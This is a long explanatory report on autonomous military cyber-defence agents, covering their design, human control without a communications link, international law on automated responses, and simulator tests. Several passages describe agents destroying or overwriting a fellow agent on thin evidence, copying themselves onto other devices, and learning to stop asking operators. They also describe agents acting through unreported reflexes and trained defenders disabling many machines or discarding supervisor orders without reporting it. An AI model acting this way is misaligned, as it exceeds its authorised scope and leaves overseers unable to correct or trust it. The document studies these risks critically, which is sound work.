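The agent would shut down the radio unless the chance of an intruder fell below about 56 per cent, in which case it would do nothing. Whoever wrote the scores before the mission therefore decided how sure the agent must be before it shuts down the radio of a crew under fire. In an emergency, the agent also takes one of the first plans it finds, so it may miss a better one.

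**Acting** requires the powers of a system administrator. The agent carries out each step completely or not at all, then checks whether it had the expected effect and adjusts the plan if it did not. Besides deleting and restoring files, the agent can plant fake files and services to slow an intruder down and learn what the intruder wants.

**Cooperation** covers an agent's dealings with other agents and with people. For example, an agent that has isolated a suspicious application might ask its command post whether to delete it. If the agent receives an authenticated order, it checks that it can carry out the order, replies, and reports the result. If it receives no answer, it decides for itself. Agents can also negotiate with each other. An agent warned about a service it is running may shut the service down at once, finish its current task first, agree to shut it down if the other agent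 takes over some of its work, or ignore the warning.

**Learning** means keeping a record of what the agent did, what it then observed, and how good the result was. In the simplest version, an agent that has just taken actions 13 and 76 searches its memory for an episode that began the same way. It finds one that continued with actions 6 and 52 and ended with a value of 0.83. That is above the agent's minimum of 0.75, so it takes those two actions next. The weakness is that an enemy who saw the earlier episode can prepare for the same actions.

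The group leaves open how much an agent should learn during a mission. It could learn nothing, collect experience for later study without changing its behaviour, or change its behaviour and even its goals mid-mission. An agent that has learned differs somewhat from the one the army tested, so the group says armies will need new ways to certify it.

The architecture report also includes a version of the vehicle story that ends better, in which the vehicle is still in camp. The agents warn one another, refuse changes to the radios' settings and isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malicious software before the vehicle leaves. This is a plausible account of how such agents could help, but the link works and the mechanics are next to the vehicle. It therefore does not show what the agents would do without a link or people nearby, which is the situation that is supposed to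 make them necessary.

### What the agent may destroy

The group allows the agent to delete or quarantine software, but it limits destructive actions to the computer where the agent resides and requires them to follow rules of engagement.

Because the agent is limited to its own computer, it does not need to identify the attacker, and all its destructive actions stay on the lower part of the ladder of responses, where mistakes usually do little harm. But limiting where an agent may act does not cap the harm it can do there. In a vehicle under fire, switching off the wrong program could stop the brakes or the gun, and the crew might not live long enough to restart it.

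The group does not write any rules of engagement, which makes them harder to assess. It also does not explain how a programmer would turn an order such as "use the least disruptive measure" into something software can check. Its open research questions include how to shape an agent's behaviour through goals and how people might overrule those goals.

Kott and his colleagues acknowledge that the agent may "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data. They argue that an army must weigh this risk against the death and destruction the enemy would cause if the agent did not act. Their argument compares *C* with *D* from the rule for acting without approval, but leaves out *p*, the probability that the alarm is true.

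That probability could be low. The group held a workshop in Prague in October 2017, and one chapter of its report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), warns that software able to recognise a new attack tends to raise many false alarms. Human analysts then have to check those alarms, but the group assumed that an isolated agent would have no analysts to do so.

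An appendix to the architecture report follows an agent called Blue-17 through 28 seconds of combat, in a scenario that Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Kott had first published separately. At 0.2 seconds Blue-17 detects suspicious activity by Red-35, an enemy agent on the same device, and almost immediately requests instructions from its control node. At 3 seconds, having received no reply, it queries two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. At 12 seconds it acts alone and diverts Red-35 into a decoy system where it can monitor the intruder. A late reply from Blue-23 arrives at 23 seconds with an invalid signature, and Blue-17 infers that Blue-23 may be compromised. By 28 seconds it has quarantined or destroyed Blue-23, which was defending another device, and then installs a copy of itself there.

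The times are only illustrative, but even if they were ten times as long, an officer would have less than half a minute to answer the first question.

The ending is hard to reconcile with the rule that an agent may destroy things only on its own computer. Blue-17 also acts on thin evidence. It treats Red-35 cautiously because its confidence in its own judgement is low, but then overwrites a fellow agent because of one bad signature. The scenario depends on heavy interference with communications, so damaged messages are to be expected. An enemy might even send a badly forged message in a healthy agent's name so that its neighbours destroy that agent.

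The three authors do worry about agents that spread. They suggest that several devices should have to agree before an agent copies itself, and that an agent should delete itself if it detects that it is outside its intended network. The agreement rule would have protected Blue-23, but it needs the communications that Blue-17 has just lost.

Kott and his colleagues reject any comparison with the "good viruses" that security specialists had long argued against. Their agent copies itself only under strict conditions and within a friendly network, and it is for military use, where they think the old objections do not apply. The point about restricted copying is fair, but the point about military use is weaker because Cobb and Lee wrote their objections in 2014 with governments and armed forces in mind.

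### Control without a link

The architecture report requires that people be able, when circumstances allow, to observe, direct and change what the agent does. Kott adds that "human control will often be impossible". Workshop participants had asked how to ensure that an agent would not take undesirable destructive actions, and several of their answers depend on people staying in contact with the agent, which Kott expects will often not be possible.

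Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner wrote the workshop's chapter on preventing a "killer robot". They judge an agent's danger by how much harm it could do (its impact) and how far that harm could extend (its reach), and would limit both to what the mission needs. Their restrictions include manual overrides, back doors, and a requirement for human input before certain actions. An agent isolated from its operators cannot receive an override, and if it needs their input before acting, it will be safe but of little use. The three authors concede that restrictions may prevent a system from meeting its mission.

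Other proposals in the workshop report by Kott and colleagues would still work if a link were lost. Designers can physically separate a vehicle's weapons from anything the agent controls. They can install three agents of different design and let the majority decide. They can also keep the agent's rules in a sealed part of the software and make the agent destroy itself if anything alters them, although an enemy who learned of this could get rid of the agent by tampering with its rules.

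The separation of weapons is probably the most useful of these, because it works even if the agent is completely wrong, but it doesn't help the crew who lose their radio.

Benjamin Blakely and Paul Théron proposed a sequence of steps for an agent to reach a decision. It first looks for a pattern it already knows, then tries to learn from the current situation, and then asks a human operator. If there is no operator or no time, it skips that step and estimates the consequences several moves ahead. If it still has no acceptable answer, it enters a fail-safe state. An agent that does nothing may leave the enemy in control, and one that shuts down may disable the vehicle too. Blakely and Théron accept that no single fail-safe state suits every case, so someone must choose one before each mission.

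This is pre-authorisation, about as far as human control can go when the link is down. A commander might allow an isolated agent to quarantine a file but not delete it, or to restart a radio but not switch it off during combat. The group's design allows for such orders but offers no tested set of them. By contrast, another chapter gives the agent a base layer of reflexes that the operator presumably cannot override, and that the agent may not even report while it is keeping radio silence. No human would be on the loop for those actions, even if the operator were sitting in the vehicle.

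Stealth can have a similar effect. Enemy software may notice when an agent reads a sensor, so the group suggests that an agent trying to stay hidden should read its sensors only when it needs to. The group acknowledges that the agent may then cut itself off from outside orders.

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott point out that Blue-17 might also learn from experience that asking its control node is generally fruitless, and stop asking. An example from the workshop shows how easily a designer could encourage this. Guarino and two colleagues sketched a simple agent that manages decoy servers and calls for help when it sees an attack. Part of its reward is the number of justified calls divided by the number of false ones. An agent that makes 50 justified calls and 25 false ones scores 2 on this part, while one that makes 10 justified calls and one false one scores 10, although it has reported only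 a fifth as many attacks. The agent would learn from this reward not to call when in doubt, which is when a person's opinion would be most useful.

Members of the group also differed about unexpected behaviour. Theron and colleagues thought that groups of agents might act in ways nobody had programmed, and that this could usefully confuse the enemy. Blowers and her co-authors described how it could instead cause harm. If each gateway on a network learned to slow down when traffic suddenly rose, all the gateways could slow down together in an emergency, when everyone sends messages at once. They recommended giving agents different logic and testing them alone, then in groups, then in realistic copies of the networks they would defend, but thought that developing suitable tests still required basic research.

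In 2019 the group estimated that development would take eight or nine years. The first two years would cover planning and carrying out actions, and would end with trials against experienced human defenders. The next three would cover learning. Work on how agents deal with people, and whether people can trust them, would begin only after that.

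## International law and responses made by machines, 2017 to 2026

Kott's group confined its agent's destructive actions to the computer the agent ran on, so the group did not have to consider what other countries might object to. That question arises once software disables a machine in another country.

In 2017 a group of experts convened by the Tallinn centre published *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which added peacetime operations to the first manual's account of cyber warfare. Its 154 rules are not binding. The manual defines software agents and worms but does not examine the legal consequences when such programs act by themselves. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) addresses that question in chapters by lawyers, officers and engineers.

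A single case can test most of the rules. An attacker is deleting records on an army's supply network by sending commands through a server in another country, the host state. The hosting company that owns the server does not know about the attack, and the same server runs the payment page of a town's tax office. The army's software traces the commands to the server, enters it and acts without waiting for approval. It could end the attacker's program and leave everything else running, or shut the server down until somebody restarts it. It could also overwrite the firmware, the built-in code a computer needs to start, so that the company has to replace a part.

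### The host state's sovereignty

The army could instead block the server's traffic at its own perimeter, which raises very few legal questions. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, explains in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume that such a measure takes place on the defending state's own territory and so does not violate another state's sovereignty. The army does not have to warn anyone, and if the alarm was false, it has still done nothing unlawful to the host state.

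Whether an action on the server itself violates the host state's sovereignty depends mainly on its effect. According to Schmitt, physical damage that is more than trivial is clearly a violation. Under the prevailing view, so is a permanent loss of function, or a fault that forces the owner to repair or replace hardware. Overwriting the firmware would therefore count. There is no consensus on lesser effects. France regards any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach, so even ending the attacker's program might breach French sovereignty if the server were in France.

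A state can also violate sovereignty by interfering with work that only governments do, even without causing physical damage. Schmitt's examples include tax collection. If the software shuts the server down on the evening tax payments are due, the defending state may have interfered with the host's tax collection without knowing that the machine was involved. Its ignorance is no excuse, because a breach of sovereignty does not depend on intent.

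Britain rejects the premise that violating territorial sovereignty by cyber means is unlawful in itself. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said he was not persuaded that current law contains a specific rule against it. On this view, disabling the server would be unlawful only if it amounted to a use of force or a prohibited intervention. Intervention means coercing a state in matters it is free to decide for itself, such as its elections, and software that shuts down a relay is not meant to change the host state's policy. The same action could therefore need a legal excuse under the French view but not under the British one.

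NATO's AJP-3.20 treats sovereignty as a rule that states can violate, though Britain entered a reservation on that point. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) counts the doctrine among public statements of the allies' legal views.

Most allies have since gone on record. Agnes Kasper, who heads the Tallinn centre's law branch, and her former colleague Karine Veersalu compiled the published positions as they stood in early 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports their count:

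| Position on international law in cyberspace | NATO members |
|---|---|
| Own national position | 17 |
| Only the European Union's joint declaration of November 2024 | 10 |
| None (Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Turkey) | 5 |

Kasper and Veersalu found that most allies treat sovereignty as a rule, while Britain, with some American support, treats it as a guiding principle. Most allies would probably call substantial harm on another state's territory a breach and would not object to negligible effects. They judge everything in between case by case, including shutting down a foreign server for an evening. An officer programming a response would most want a clear answer for these cases.

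The figure of 27 out of 32 also overstates how firm the agreement is. The positions differ greatly in detail, and Kasper and Veersalu warn that a state's silence on an issue does not mean it agrees.

### Countermeasures

If the response violates the host's sovereignty, the defending state needs a justification. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examined the main justifications and concluded that software probably could not apply any of them lawfully without human help.

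The law of countermeasures does not justify acting against the host state, because a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong, and the host state has committed none. Schmitt describes a countermeasure that accidentally spreads into a third country and permanently disables equipment there. It may be lawful towards the attacking state and still violate the third country's sovereignty. The relay case is harder to justify because the harm to the third country is not accidental.

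A countermeasure need not target the machines used in the attack. If the defending state can show that a particular government is behind the deletions, it may lawfully disrupt an unrelated system in that country. This would be of little use to software built to find a relay and switch it off.

A state can take a countermeasure against the host state if the host has itself broken a duty. Most allies think a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations, although Britain and the United States say this is not yet a binding rule in cyberspace. When the software finds the server, the host government almost certainly doesn't know about it. Somebody would have to tell the government and give it time to act, which may take a day.

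Suppose instead that the server belongs to the attacking state. The remaining conditions then matter:

- **Attribution.** The defender must establish that a state is legally responsible, for example because it instructed or controlled the hackers. Stroppa accepts that software can help identify the machine from its network address or serial number. Connecting the machine to a government may require informants, intercepted conversations and a judgement about how reliable they are.
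- **Notice.** The injured state must normally call on the other to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. There is an exception for urgent cases. France, the Netherlands and the United States oppose a duty to give notice that would let the other side prepare, and Britain objects to notice that would reveal sensitive capabilities. Stroppa thinks that even in an urgent case the injured state must first demand that the attack stop, though some scholars doubt that this duty exists. Software could send the demand in a fraction of a second, but a demand that leaves no time to comply is hardly a demand.
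- **Proportionality.** The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake. A program can count deleted records, but their number does not show how much they mattered.
- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the state should choose a measure it can undo, and it must stop once the other side complies. Ending a program meets this condition better than overwriting firmware. The manual's experts disagreed about whether a state with several reversible options must choose the one that is easiest to reverse.

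A state that is mistaken about any of these may be responsible for the consequences. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the articles on state responsibility, wrote that a state taking countermeasures does so at its own risk. Most of the manual's experts agreed, while a minority would excuse an honest and reasonable error. Schmitt agrees with the majority and thinks autonomy strengthens the argument, because a state that gives up control over an operation should bear the risk of what goes wrong. On this view, the defending state is responsible for *C*, the harm from a wrong action in the rule for acting without approval. Otherwise a government could automate freely and leave foreigners to bear the consequences of its errors.

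### Necessity

On paper, necessity suits the relay case much better. This plea allows a state to break an obligation, even towards an innocent country, if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The attacker need not be a state, and the defending state does not have to know who the attacker is or send the host any of the notices that a countermeasure requires.

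The requirement that the act be "the only way" is the hardest to meet. If the army can stop the deletions by blocking the server's traffic, it does not need to disable the server. The plea becomes plausible only after the block has failed, and if it failed because the attacker keeps changing relays, disabling one relay may not work either. The plea would be stronger if the server held something the attack depended on, such as the only copy of the instructions for the next stage.

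The peril must also be grave. According to Schmitt, this depends on the interest the attack endangers, so an attack on critical infrastructure does not automatically qualify, though policymakers often assume it does. A supply network may be vital in the week before a deployment but only useful a month later. The response must not seriously harm an essential interest of the host state, and the defending state must not have contributed to the situation. If its army had ignored a known flaw for a year, the defending state might have to argue that it met this last condition.

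France says that a government cannot invoke necessity systematically and must make a political decision in each case. This is close to a direct objection to automating that decision. A government could identify its essential interests in advance, and software could check whether a block had worked, but a standing instruction to disable foreign relays would still be systematic.

### Self-defence

The right of self-defence permits force only against an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice has described as the gravest form of the use of force. The manual's experts used an operation's scale and effects to judge whether it was an armed attack. An operation that kills people or destroys significant property qualifies, while spying, theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services do not. Deleting supply records would probably not qualify unless it caused more serious harm.

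States differ on how to treat serious harm that isn't physical. Stroppa lists Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain among those that require injury or damage, while France, Norway and Singapore may include severe effects on critical infrastructure. The United States recognises a right to respond to any illegal use of force, however small. A multinational headquarters that ran one defensive program for all its members would have to choose among these thresholds when it configured the software.

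Even a real armed attack would not automatically justify force against the server. Force must be the last resort, no greater than needed to end the attack, and close to it in time. Many governments also accept force on another state's territory only if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the attack itself. The host government can't show whether it is willing if nobody has told it. (Some lawyers reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine altogether when the host is not responsible for the attack.)

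The manual's experts were more forgiving of mistakes about self-defence than of mistakes about countermeasures. They would excuse a reasonable error about the need for self-defence, because failing to respond to an armed attack can be so serious. But an error about where the legal threshold lies is a mistake of law, which is no excuse. If a programmer sets the threshold too low, every response based on it may be unlawful, even if the software assesses the facts correctly.

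### What software could check

For the relay case, the work might divide as follows.

| Legal question | What software could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Whether the server still runs after the action | Whether the effect is negligible, and which public services depend on the machine |
| Attribution | Where the commands came from, and whether the code matches earlier attacks | Whether a state directed the attackers |
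| Notice | Whether somebody has sent a demand, and when | Whether the case is urgent enough to skip it |
| Proportionality | How many machines the action affects and for how long | How serious the original wrong was |
| Reversibility | Whether a tested way of undoing the action exists | Whether the owner will lose something in the meantime that nobody can restore |
| Necessity | Whether the block at home has failed | Whether an essential interest is in grave danger |
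| Self-defence | Which systems have stopped or suffered damage | Whether this is an armed attack, and whether the host will act |

Stroppa's reason for drawing such a line is partly outdated. She argued that a programmer cannot encode scale and effects because they are qualitative, but language models now routinely give qualitative assessments. The stronger objections are that much of the evidence lies outside the network and that some of the questions require a government's decision rather than a prediction. A model might estimate an attack's danger very well, but its estimate would not commit a cabinet to treating the supply network as an essential interest.

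Stroppa would allow software to carry out retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as blocking traffic or watching the intruder in a decoy system. She also suggests that software might gain access to the attacker's network and leave people to decide how to use that access. That seems riskier than she implies, because some governments regard even spying through a network as a violation of sovereignty.

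Another solution is to ask for the host state's consent in advance. Consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful, and Schmitt lists it among the available justifications, though he focuses on the others. Two allies could agree that either may end a hostile program on a server in the other's territory, provided it leaves the rest of the machine running and reports the action within an hour. Software could check most of those terms. The agreement would help only with relays in countries that had signed it, and an attacker who knew of it could rent a server elsewhere.

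In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, the law professor Peter Margulies proposes instead that victim states should have some latitude over proportionality, in both countermeasures and self-defence, if they have taken precautions beforehand. They would map an adversary's network in advance, use a second system to monitor the defensive one, prepare repairs for damage in third countries, and review how the software performed. He acknowledges that some of this describes what the law should become rather than what it is. The map would be of little use if the attacker had rented the relay the day before. Planned repairs are more promising, since the army could restart the tax office's page and tell the hosting company how the intruder got in.

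### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

If the host state is at war on the attacker's side, its neutrality is no longer an issue and the legal questions change. The law of armed conflict places its strictest limits on "attacks", which it defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers have argued for years about when a cyber operation is violent enough to count as an attack.

Liivoja orders the answers by breadth in *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (Lieber Institute, 2026). Each answer would require the army's software to predict something different about the server.

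| An operation is an attack if it | What would count in the relay case | What the software must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Is likely to injure people or physically damage objects | An outage that stops equipment on which somebody's life depends | Physical harm, including harm far from the server |
| Forces someone to replace physical components | Overwriting the firmware so that a part needs replacing | Whether reinstalling software would be enough to repair it |
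| Disables a system, even without physical damage | Shutting the server down | Which services will stop |
| Corrupts or destroys data, even if the system still works | Deleting tax records along with the attacker's files | What the files are, and whether copies exist |

A still narrower view is that a cyber operation is never an attack, because it involves no violence in itself. Liivoja knows of nobody who defends this view publicly, though some governments that refuse to discuss the subject may hold it.

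*Tallinn Manual 2.0* adopted the test of injury or physical damage, the only one on which all its experts agreed. Most of them counted the need to replace components as damage, while a minority took a broader view of lost function. Ukraine has recently endorsed both the physical damage test and the component replacement test. Several states now accept that data itself can be an object of attack, but several NATO members want to consider the question further.

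Under a narrow threshold, the software has fewer legal tests to apply, but the one that remains can be the hardest. A program can inspect a server and determine that a shutdown will stop the tax page, but it is much harder to discover that a clinic across town uses the same server to check which patients are allergic to penicillin. A drawback of the broadest threshold is that the software may have to read a stranger's files to learn whose data it might destroy.

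### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

If disabling the server is an attack, the principle of distinction requires the army to direct it at a military objective. A commercial server is normally civilian, but its use can make it a military objective, and relaying commands against an army's supplies may be enough. If the attacker moves to another relay at 22:15, a strike at 22:20 may hit a server that is civilian again and handles only tax payments. Software is well suited to checking whether a server is still relaying commands, provided that the attacker isn't faking the traffic.

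Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The disagreement over whether data is an object affects this comparison. If tax records are objects, losing them counts as civilian harm, but if not, the software may leave them out. The advantage is also hard to estimate, because cutting off a relay could save the supply network if it is the attacker's only one, but might gain a few seconds if it is one of fifty.

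The law also requires precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that reduce civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The army's software should therefore end the attacker's program rather than shut down the server if both would work, and should prefer to target a relay with no other users. Even when an operation does not amount to an attack, the armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians.

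Eric Talbot Jensen, a former American military lawyer, argues in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume that none of this requires a person to make the final choice. He uses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target hidden by cloud, relying on the aircraft's computer and on colleagues who checked the target beforehand. Jensen concludes that everyone who plans an attack already shares responsibility for it, and that they can still do so when software carries it out.

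The comparison fits an attack on a server that analysts have studied for weeks, but it fits the relay case poorly. Ekelhof's pilot could trust the system because a lawyer and a targeting team had examined that particular target, whereas nobody has examined a relay that the software found ten seconds ago.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the opposite view and says that those who plan and carry out attacks must themselves make the legal judgements. The United States answers that the law is meant to achieve results, so human control can be useful but is not an end in itself. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says that a system can learn proportionality from examples only if somebody labels past attacks as proportionate or excessive, and that the rule depends so much on context that precise labels may hardly exist.

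Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee much judgement. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) warns that faster, AI-assisted targeting may leave human lawyers reviewing strikes under severe time pressure, and cites recent reporting on American strikes against Iran.

### Who answers for the software

When an automated response goes wrong, it is fairly easy to say which state is responsible. Samuli Haataja's chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume explains that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Software is a tool those forces use, so the state is also responsible if the software does something its operators did not expect, such as shutting down the wrong server.

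A state does not avoid legal responsibility for its cyber defence by hiring a company. Haataja discusses a government that authorises a private firm to defend official networks by passive means only. If the firm hacks back anyway, the state is still responsible, because the firm was doing the job the state had given it. Hiller's plan to let internet providers run defensive systems could therefore expose a government to claims from abroad if it gave the providers official powers.

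Individual guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who switches on unpredictable software may have been only careless or reckless. Liivoja and Väljataga concede that international criminal law does not deal with this adequately.

A weapons review is supposed to find problems before anyone uses the software. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its 174 member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, who have both worked on Australian military law, describe in the same volume how a state might review autonomous cyber software. Reviewers would examine how it spreads, what triggers it, what harm it does and what kind of system it targets.

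Each state decides for itself what counts as a weapon, and few have said publicly that they review cyber tools. Britain, Australia and the United States have, though the United States is not a party to the protocol. If a state defines weapons by the damage they cause, a program that only shuts servers down for an hour might not count as one.

Defensive software may also be harder to review than an offensive weapon. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that offensive cyber tools are usually made for one operation, so lawyers can study the target and the expected effects. A program that hunts for relays has to work against machines nobody has chosen in advance, in peace as well as war. Jensen expects states to repeat the review if software keeps learning after approval.

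### Whether the law needs a human decision-maker

Several of these writers think existing law is adequate. Schmitt writes that "the normative architecture appears sound" for sovereignty and intervention. He thinks autonomy makes the consequences of an operation less certain, so the rules become harder to apply but do not change. An Australian Army research paper, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, reaches a similar conclusion but adds that autonomous software increases the risk of violations, particularly when it uses AI.

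In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School writes that international law arguably presupposes that people apply it on a state's behalf. On this view, those people must understand how the software will perform in the circumstances, work out which law governs its use and judge beforehand whether that use is lawful. They must also impose whatever limits the law requires before and during the operation.

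Like Lewis, Liivoja and Väljataga place the duty on people and states, never on the software. But they would let an operator entrust a legal assessment to a system that is technically able to make it. Lewis argues that better software would not be enough, because a person must still exercise the state's legal judgement.

An officer who switches on the relay-hunting program does not know in advance which country's server it will enter or what else that server does. Under Lewis's conditions, the officer probably knows too little to judge the action lawful. Under the more permissive view, the officer may proceed only if the software can make the missing assessments or if somebody has restricted it to situations where they are unnecessary. Neither condition is likely to hold for a relay in an unknown country, but both could hold for a block at home and perhaps for a server in a country that has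 consented.

Schmitt's claim is therefore most convincing after the software has acted. Existing law is usually enough to establish that the defending state was responsible and owes reparation. It is much less useful to an officer deciding beforehand what to let the software do, because the thresholds are disputed and some exceptions depend on a political decision about the particular case.

Governments could settle part of this by saying which automated responses they consider lawful. Liivoja considers broad reform of the treaties on armed conflict unrealistic for now and expects that law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and published positions. In the positions that Kasper and Veersalu surveyed, states explain how they interpret the law on cyber operations in general, but Stroppa found that states had said nothing about what happens when software chooses the response.

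## Tests of trained and language-model defenders, 2019 to 2026

An officer who decides beforehand what software may do needs to know how often it acts wrongly. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to measure this for two kinds of autonomous agent, trained defenders and language-model defenders. Trained defenders learn by trial and error, usually on a simulated network. Language-model defenders use programs that have learned from large amounts of text and can read log files or write commands.

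Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they knew of no defender in everyday use that had learned its responses by trial and error. Organisations instead use fixed playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known pattern appears.

### Learning to defend a simulated network

Trained defenders learn by a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which in cyber defence is usually a negative number for damage and disruption. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability that depends on the observation. Training raises the probability of actions that led to better totals and lowers the probability of the rest. The total for a run of *T* steps is

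*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T

and training looks for the policy with the highest average *R*.

Many researchers train their agents on CybORG, a simulator that began in Australian defence research. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) describes CybORG's simulated mode as a finite state machine, in which an action changes the state of the network only if certain conditions hold. For example, an attacker might have to find a machine before trying to break into it. CybORG also has a mode that runs on virtual machines, but the code for that mode is not public.

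Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research through The Technical Cooperation Program, which has used CybORG since 2021 for a series of contests called CAGE. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two contests required an agent to defend a small office network, and the third required several agents to protect a network of drones. In the fourth, a team of agents with limited communication defends a larger office network.

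In the second contest, an agent typically saw 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. Each group of four showed whether anyone had scanned or attacked that machine and how far an intruder seemed to have got. The agent could examine a machine more closely, remove a malicious program, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy.

The reward determines how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 points for each step an intruder spends on the main server. If restoring the server prevents one step of damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of an intruder is above 10 per cent. If it prevents five steps, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. As with the NATO group's vehicle agent, these figures determine how certain the agent must be before it acts, though a commander may never see them.

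Agents trained this way can restore many machines. In the fourth contest, a defender loses one point each time it restores a machine. Rice and colleagues found that these penalties made up 41.4 per cent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the contest's two best-known defenders. That equals nearly 80 restorations in a run of 500 steps. Fewer than half of them were justified by KEEP's own criterion.

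### What a CAGE score is worth

Early results looked excellent. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that won a contest in which defenders lost 10 points for every step an intruder held the operational server. Its worst average score was −8.09 over 100 steps, so the intruder held the server for less than one step on average. However, the agent faced only two active attackers, both scripted, and a third that did nothing.

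Scores in the fourth contest are lower because the runs are longer and the rewards differ. Rice and colleagues reran the two leading defenders, then changed the attacker. The new attacker could take the same actions as the old one but broke in faster and returned more often to machines it already controlled.

| Defender | Published score | Repeat runs | Against the changed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
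| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

The published scores proved accurate, but losses grew about sixfold against a more determined attacker that used no new technique. A commander who had read only those scores would have badly underestimated the damage from such an attacker.

Small differences between entries mean little, because the repeat runs left an uncertainty of about 20 points around each defender's score, and only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the contest's leaderboard. Chance also affects the results of training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, and the results ranged from −316.72 to −189.97.

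Rice and colleagues' most useful finding for human oversight began as a mistake in their own work. They had written a scripted supervisor that knew which machines the attacker held. Against the changed attacker, KEEP carried out only 60.5 per cent of the supervisor's orders and H-MARL 35.8 per cent. The simulator discards any order sent to a busy agent without showing an error message, and restoring a machine takes five steps. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point.

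When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, almost every order took effect, and the average score improved by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL. Rice and colleagues had first concluded that H-MARL was much harder to direct, but most of that difference disappeared with this change. Other systems might not discard orders in this way, but an officer on the loop has little control if the software can discard an order without reporting it, and the usual contest scores would not show this.

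### From the simulator to a running network

A trained policy may fail on a real network for several reasons. Its observations leave out most of what a human defender would look at, such as what each server is for. Many policies also work only with a fixed number of machines, so adding a printer can mean training the agent again. And a policy is a large set of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

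*Beyond CAGE* (2022), by a team that had entered the second contest, tested the team's agents on altered networks, and all of them did worse. They also did worse against an unfamiliar attack strategy, even though it was less efficient than those they had trained against. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success fell as low as 66 per cent when policies moved from a simulator to a network running real software.

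*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attackers in ways that badly disrupt ordinary traffic. A Swedish experiment came close to testing this.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested autonomous incident response agents on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a realistic practice network. The test network had 37 virtual machines and imitated one that tracks aircraft maintenance and spare parts. An automated attacker targeted it for two hours while simulated employees sent e-mails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defending agent checked for new alerts and could switch off a machine or cut its connections to other parts of the network.

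The agents had trained for 2 million steps in a simulator. At 30 seconds a step, that would have taken almost two years on the range. Unlike most earlier designs, the agents represented the network as a set of related objects, so they could handle added or missing machines. Removing a few machines did not significantly affect the results.

Each machine that the attacker controlled or the defender disabled added penalty points at every step. The table gives the average penalty with simulated employees present, and lower is better. One attacker went straight for the payroll server, while the other explored the network.

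| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing was hard to beat, as in DARPA's 2016 contest. The ordinary trained agent kept the attacker out well but disabled so many machines that it did worse than the simple rule. The agent trained with false alarms waited longer before acting and beat the rule against both attackers. Against the direct attacker, the presence of employees more than doubled the ordinary agent's cost, from 6,307 to 13,205, mainly because harmless activity set off alerts.

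The agents could not reconnect a machine, so wrongly switching off one with an availability value of 4 after ten minutes lost 880 points by the end. An agent that could undo its errors might have done much better. The result also depends on the scoring weights. Against the direct attacker, break-ins would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for the best agent to score better than doing nothing.

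The people did best against the exploring attacker because they were much better at ignoring false alarms. Only five people took part, all experienced in reading logs, so the size of their lead is uncertain. Nyberg and colleagues concluded that their approach was still far from practical use.

A larger but less realistic comparison with people had a closer result. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 online workers choose one of six points on a diagram to protect, 40 times in a row. The automated defenders led in rounds 11 to 20, but the people finished slightly ahead. The study was not designed to test the final gap statistically.

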